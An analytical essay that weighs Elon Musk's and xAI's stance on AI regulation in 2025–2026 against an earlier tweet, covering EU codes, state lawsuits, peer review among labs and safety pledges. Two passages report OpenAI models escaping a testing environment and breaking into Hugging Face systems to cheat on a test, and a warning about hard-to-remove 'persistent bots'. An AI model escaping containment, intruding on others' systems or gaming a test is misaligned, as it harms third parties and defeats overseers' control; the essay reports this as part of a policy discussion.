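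However, Tesla had been subject to vehicle safety rules since it sold its first car, as Musk had told the governors, so he didn't need to ask for them in a thread about a research laboratory. He also tended to treat self-driving as harmless. In March 2023 he called it "obviously useful" AI in the same remarks in which he asked for a regulator. SB 1047 would probably not have applied to Tesla's driving software, which was small compared with the largest language models.

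Musk probably meant rules for AI development in general, and named Tesla to show that he was not asking for an exemption. If so, the recall is weak evidence against him, because a company can accept regulation and still dispute what the regulator finds. Tesla's hostility to the crash reports is harder to defend, because the reports gave the government the kind of insight that Musk had asked for in 2017. But Tesla wanted the reporting order dropped for every company, and the trade group for most of its competitors also complained about it, so Tesla was not asking for special treatment.

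In October 2024 Musk asked for a rule on Tesla's kind of AI, telling investors that he wanted "a federal approval process for autonomous vehicles" in place of state laws that he found "incredibly painful" to navigate. In principle this is stricter than letting carmakers certify themselves, because officials would have to approve the vehicles first. It would also have let Tesla deploy driverless cars nationwide with a single approval, and how well it protected the public would have depended on how hard that approval was to get.

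## Musk's opposition to AI rules in 2025 and 2026, and the tweet as evidence against him

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, xAI still faced AI rules in Europe and in several American states. It accepted some and fought others, and in 2026 Musk began arguing that AI companies should mostly supervise each other.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on every company that supplies general-purpose AI models, and further duties on the few that supply the most advanced ones. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all suppliers, and its safety and security chapter is only for those with the most advanced models. Signing saves a company some paperwork and gives it more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code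 of Practice*.

On 31 July xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Shah, 2025) quotes the company's statement that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as signatories of the code and notes separately that xAI signed only the safety chapter. xAI must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright requirements, but it has to prove its compliance in some other way.

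This decision fits the tweet fairly well. The safety chapter is the part of the code that deals specifically with advanced AI, and xAI could have refused it, as Meta refused the whole code. But signing required little sacrifice, because the Act binds xAI either way.

### Lawsuits against state laws

xAI was less accommodating in California. Newsom had signed a law called AB 2013 in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. It covers developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use, and requires them to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. The summary has to address twelve topics, according to the court's description in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explained that an illustrator might learn from it where a dataset came from and when the developer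 collected it, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Its complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists three constitutional claims: that the law compels speech, that it takes private property, and that it is too vague.

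Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He criticized xAI for its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He ruled that xAI had failed to show it was likely to win, but did not decide whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so California could still enforce the law.

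AB 2013 is a mild form of what the tweet asked for. It applies to xAI and its competitors alike, concerns how companies develop AI, and requires them to disclose information but not to seek permission. It also provides something like the insight that Musk wanted governments to have in 2017, but it gives the information to the public too. xAI can reasonably object to that, since a company could describe its data to a regulator in confidence without helping its competitors. But the competitors seem to be managing. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, says that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply. The compelled-speech claim could also have broader effects than the trade-secrets claim. If the courts accepted a strong form of it, governments might find it harder to defend other reporting requirements, including ones about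 safety.

xAI has also sued over a Colorado law of 2024. As passed, that law required developers of AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. This is further from the dangers Musk usually had in mind when he asked for regulation. Neither lawsuit contradicts the tweet by itself.

### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla also had a new dispute with NHTSA over the Cybercab, a driverless taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. Techdirt, a technology blog openly hostile to Musk, reported on 11 September 2026 that the agency was investigating the Cybercabs Tesla had deployed in Austin. Some federal safety standards assume that a car has a human driver, and a company whose design cannot meet them may ask for a two-year exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had won approval that summer, but according to Techdirt,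 Tesla refused to take part in the process. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thought the investigation probably meant that the agency was "super frustrated with Tesla".

The investigation does not establish a violation, and Tesla may be able to show that the Cybercab meets the existing standards without an exemption. The dispute is also about vehicle safety rules, which the tweet probably did not refer to. Tesla's conduct conflicts more with Musk's October 2024 request for a federal approval process than with the tweet. The exemption process is the closest thing the United States has to what he requested, and Tesla put its cars on the road without an exemption.

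### Peer review by competitors

Musk's statements in 2026 are more directly relevant to the tweet than these disputes, because he was talking about the most advanced AI models. On 23 July The Economist published an interview in which he proposed that the leading AI companies review each other's models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that the companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. Each would give its competitors a week or two of early access to a new model, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would act only if a company was not working to fix a problem that the others had flagged.

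Musk wanted this to start immediately, and considered even six months a long delay at the current pace of AI development. He argued for keeping officials out of the routine work because someone in government who lacks "a deep technical understanding" and does not work at the frontier of AI would struggle to judge whether a company should release a model.

Musk's plan has some merit. Competitors have the expertise to find faults and a motive to look for them. In 2017 Musk argued that competition drives companies to neglect safety, and peer review would direct some of that rivalry toward finding faults. But a company might also exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor, or overlook one in the hope of similar treatment. If a company disagreed with its reviewers, the government would presumably have to decide who was right, and Musk thought it poorly qualified to judge.

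A competitor with access a week or two before release would also have little chance of preventing accidents that happen earlier. The day after Musk recorded the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal test.

The other companies had rejected Musk's proposal by mid-September, according to *Elon Musk schlägt vor, dass sich KI-Firmen gegenseitig kontrollieren* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten ("Elon Musk proposes that AI companies monitor each other"). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchanged information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that xAI had not joined, but they did not show each other unreleased models. Altman and Amodei preferred to give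 access to independent evaluators, which would provide outside scrutiny without letting a competitor study a new product before its release.

Of Musk's three main statements in 2026, this one comes closest to contradicting the tweet. A government that steps in only after a company ignores its competitors' warnings is still regulating in a sense, and it would need legal powers to intervene. But most developers would never deal with it. The tweet also covered "all orgs", but a club of leading companies would leave out universities, smaller laboratories and perhaps Chinese companies.

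The conflict with Musk's earlier reasoning is sharper. In 2017 he also said that the government did not understand AI, but he concluded that it should set up an agency to learn. In 2026 he treated the same ignorance as a reason for it to stay in the background. His premise was weaker by then, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing AI models. xAI itself had agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of its models with the center (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). Testing a model is easier than deciding whether to allow its release, but an agency that tests models is in a better position to make that decision.

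### "Default legal"

On 1 September Musk spoke by video to G20 ministers at a meeting in North Carolina. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, asked him what foreign governments should and should not do. Musk answered that they needed an environment "relatively free of regulation", where new things are "default legal as opposed to default illegal", according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). He said the EU had an extraordinarily high level of regulation and generally made new things illegal by default, which slowed progress.

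The question suited the host government. Before the meeting, a White House official said the United States would press other countries not to create new organisations to oversee AI development, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*. Musk did not have to support that position so fully. Hassabis, who also spoke by video that day, asked the ministers to set up safety tests for AI systems, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

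"Default legal" narrows the range of rules that Musk could consistently support, but it still allows a good deal of regulation. American carmakers, for example, can sell new models without prior approval, but the cars must meet safety standards. An AI developer could likewise be free to train a model but have to report on it, test it and be held responsible for the harm it does. SB 1047, which Musk supported, would have worked roughly like this.

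The principle does exclude the strictest rule he had proposed, the pause he described to the governors in 2017, which would make AI development illegal until regulators approved it. The federal approval process he wanted for autonomous vehicles would also make them illegal by default. Musk may have meant the principle to apply to new technology in general, with AI as an exception, as he had treated it in 2017. But at the G20 meeting he was addressing ministers whom the United States was urging not to regulate AI, and press accounts do not report that he mentioned an exception.

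His answer is also somewhat inconsistent with his reply in the 2020 thread that regulation should be national and international. He could argue that he had criticized only bad foreign rules. But if foreign governments followed his advice, most AI regulation outside the United States would have to be light, and he didn't explain how light regulation would protect people from the risks he had warned about.

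### "Dario is right"

Eleven days later, Musk supported slowing AI down. Amodei, in whom he had expressed little confidence in 2020, had published an essay arguing that the leading companies should pace their work. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, explained that Amodei wanted more time between major advances in capability, rather than a halt, so that companies could evaluate each new model properly before releasing it. Amodei used the Hugging Face break-in to show how hard it had become to control AI systems that act by themselves, and warned of "persistent bots" that could spread around the internet and be almost impossible to remove. He also proposed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, which Altman promised to adopt.

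Prior (2026) reported in *Musk Backs Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* that Musk responded "Dario is right" on X, formerly Twitter. This is consistent with the concern behind the tweet and with the pause letter he signed in 2023. It is little evidence of his view on regulation, because companies might slow down by agreement, under a law or not at all, and Musk did not say which he expected. His 2017 argument implies that a voluntary slowdown would be fragile.

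Musk then joined other technology executives at the White House on 29 September to sign a voluntary pact on AI safety, which Trump called "morally binding". WBAP's *Zuckerberg, Musk And Pichai Sign ‘Morally Binding’ AI Safety Pledge* (2026) named him as a signatory. The one-page pact calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves". The pact contains no legal penalty for companies that break it, but it acknowledges that governments might later turn its steps into laws or regulations.

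On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to approve a stronger bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers of frontier models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the request, arguing that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

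Warner's board would have been much like the agency Musk described in 2017. Another sponsor of the bill, Senator Brian Schatz, made a version of Musk's old argument about shareholders by asking whether companies preparing to go public would regulate themselves rather than maximize profit. Musk does not appear to have taken a public position on Warner's bill or the other major AI bills before Congress. His silence does not show that he opposes them, but it contrasts with August 2024, when he backed SB 1047 shortly before the vote.

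### Explaining the change

Commercial interest is one possible explanation for Musk's opposition. In 2020 he had no company devoted to building frontier models, but by 2026 he had xAI. Insurance Journal pointed out that government requirements could reduce AI companies' profits if they delayed or forced changes to new models. This fits xAI's objections to disclosing its training data and to the EU's copyright rules, since both affect a valuable asset. Peer review would also have given xAI an early look at its competitors' models, although they would also have seen Grok. But xAI already existed when Musk supported SB 1047, and it signed the EU's safety chapter when Meta would not. Commercial interest therefore accounts better for xAI's choice of which rules to fight than for a general turn against regulation.

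Musk's alliance with Trump is another possible explanation. Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump, his G20 answer matched the administration's message almost exactly, and he signed Trump's pact. But he and Trump were feuding publicly in July 2025, when xAI attacked the EU's copyright rules, so loyalty is an unlikely reason for that attack. A loyal ally also would not have been quick to endorse Amodei, whom Basu called a "MAGA bogeyman". The alliance may have influenced what Musk said at official events, and perhaps what he left unsaid about bills in Congress, but it does not explain the whole pattern.

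A more charitable explanation is that Musk has always distinguished between catastrophic risks from AI, which he wants governments to address, and ordinary regulation, which he dislikes. This explains much of his record. SB 1047 and the EU's safety chapter were about severe harm from the most capable models, and he or xAI accepted both. The laws xAI fought in court concern training data and discrimination. His complaint about the EU at the G20 meeting resembles his complaint in 2017 that regulations are immortal. But the distinction doesn't explain his interview with The Economist, in which he gave the government a minor role in the safety of frontier models, even though he should have wanted a strong regulator there.

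Musk said in that interview that he objected because officials do not understand the technology well enough to decide on releases. He may believe this more strongly than he did in 2017, since AI was advancing much faster, and he mentioned that companies sometimes announced several breakthroughs in a day. A slow regulator is less useful when models change every few weeks. But the speed of AI progress was also his original reason for wanting regulators to act early, and he has not explained why an agency could not hire people who understand the technology.

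The distinction between catastrophic and ordinary risks probably best explains xAI's conduct, with commercial interest adding to its resistance to particular laws. A lower opinion of government seems more likely to explain Musk's proposal on peer review. These motives are compatible, and a lower opinion of government would also have been convenient for the owner of an AI company.

### The tweet in later criticism

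Critics seem to have made little use of the tweet. In their accounts of Musk's 2026 proposals, Quiroz-Gutierrez and Axios both described him arguing for a limited role for government, but neither mentioned the tweet. Clear, dated examples of anyone quoting it against him are hard to find. Some may exist on social media, but the press has not routinely cited it.

At least one critic has cited the 2023 pause letter instead of the tweet. The letter is better evidence against Musk because it made a specific request, which readers can easily compare with the founding of xAI that same month. His speech to the governors is also better evidence, because the reasons he gave in it conflict with his later ones. The tweet is vaguer than either. Its one concrete commitment was that regulation should cover Tesla too, and Musk does not appear to have broken it by asking for rules that exempt his own companies.
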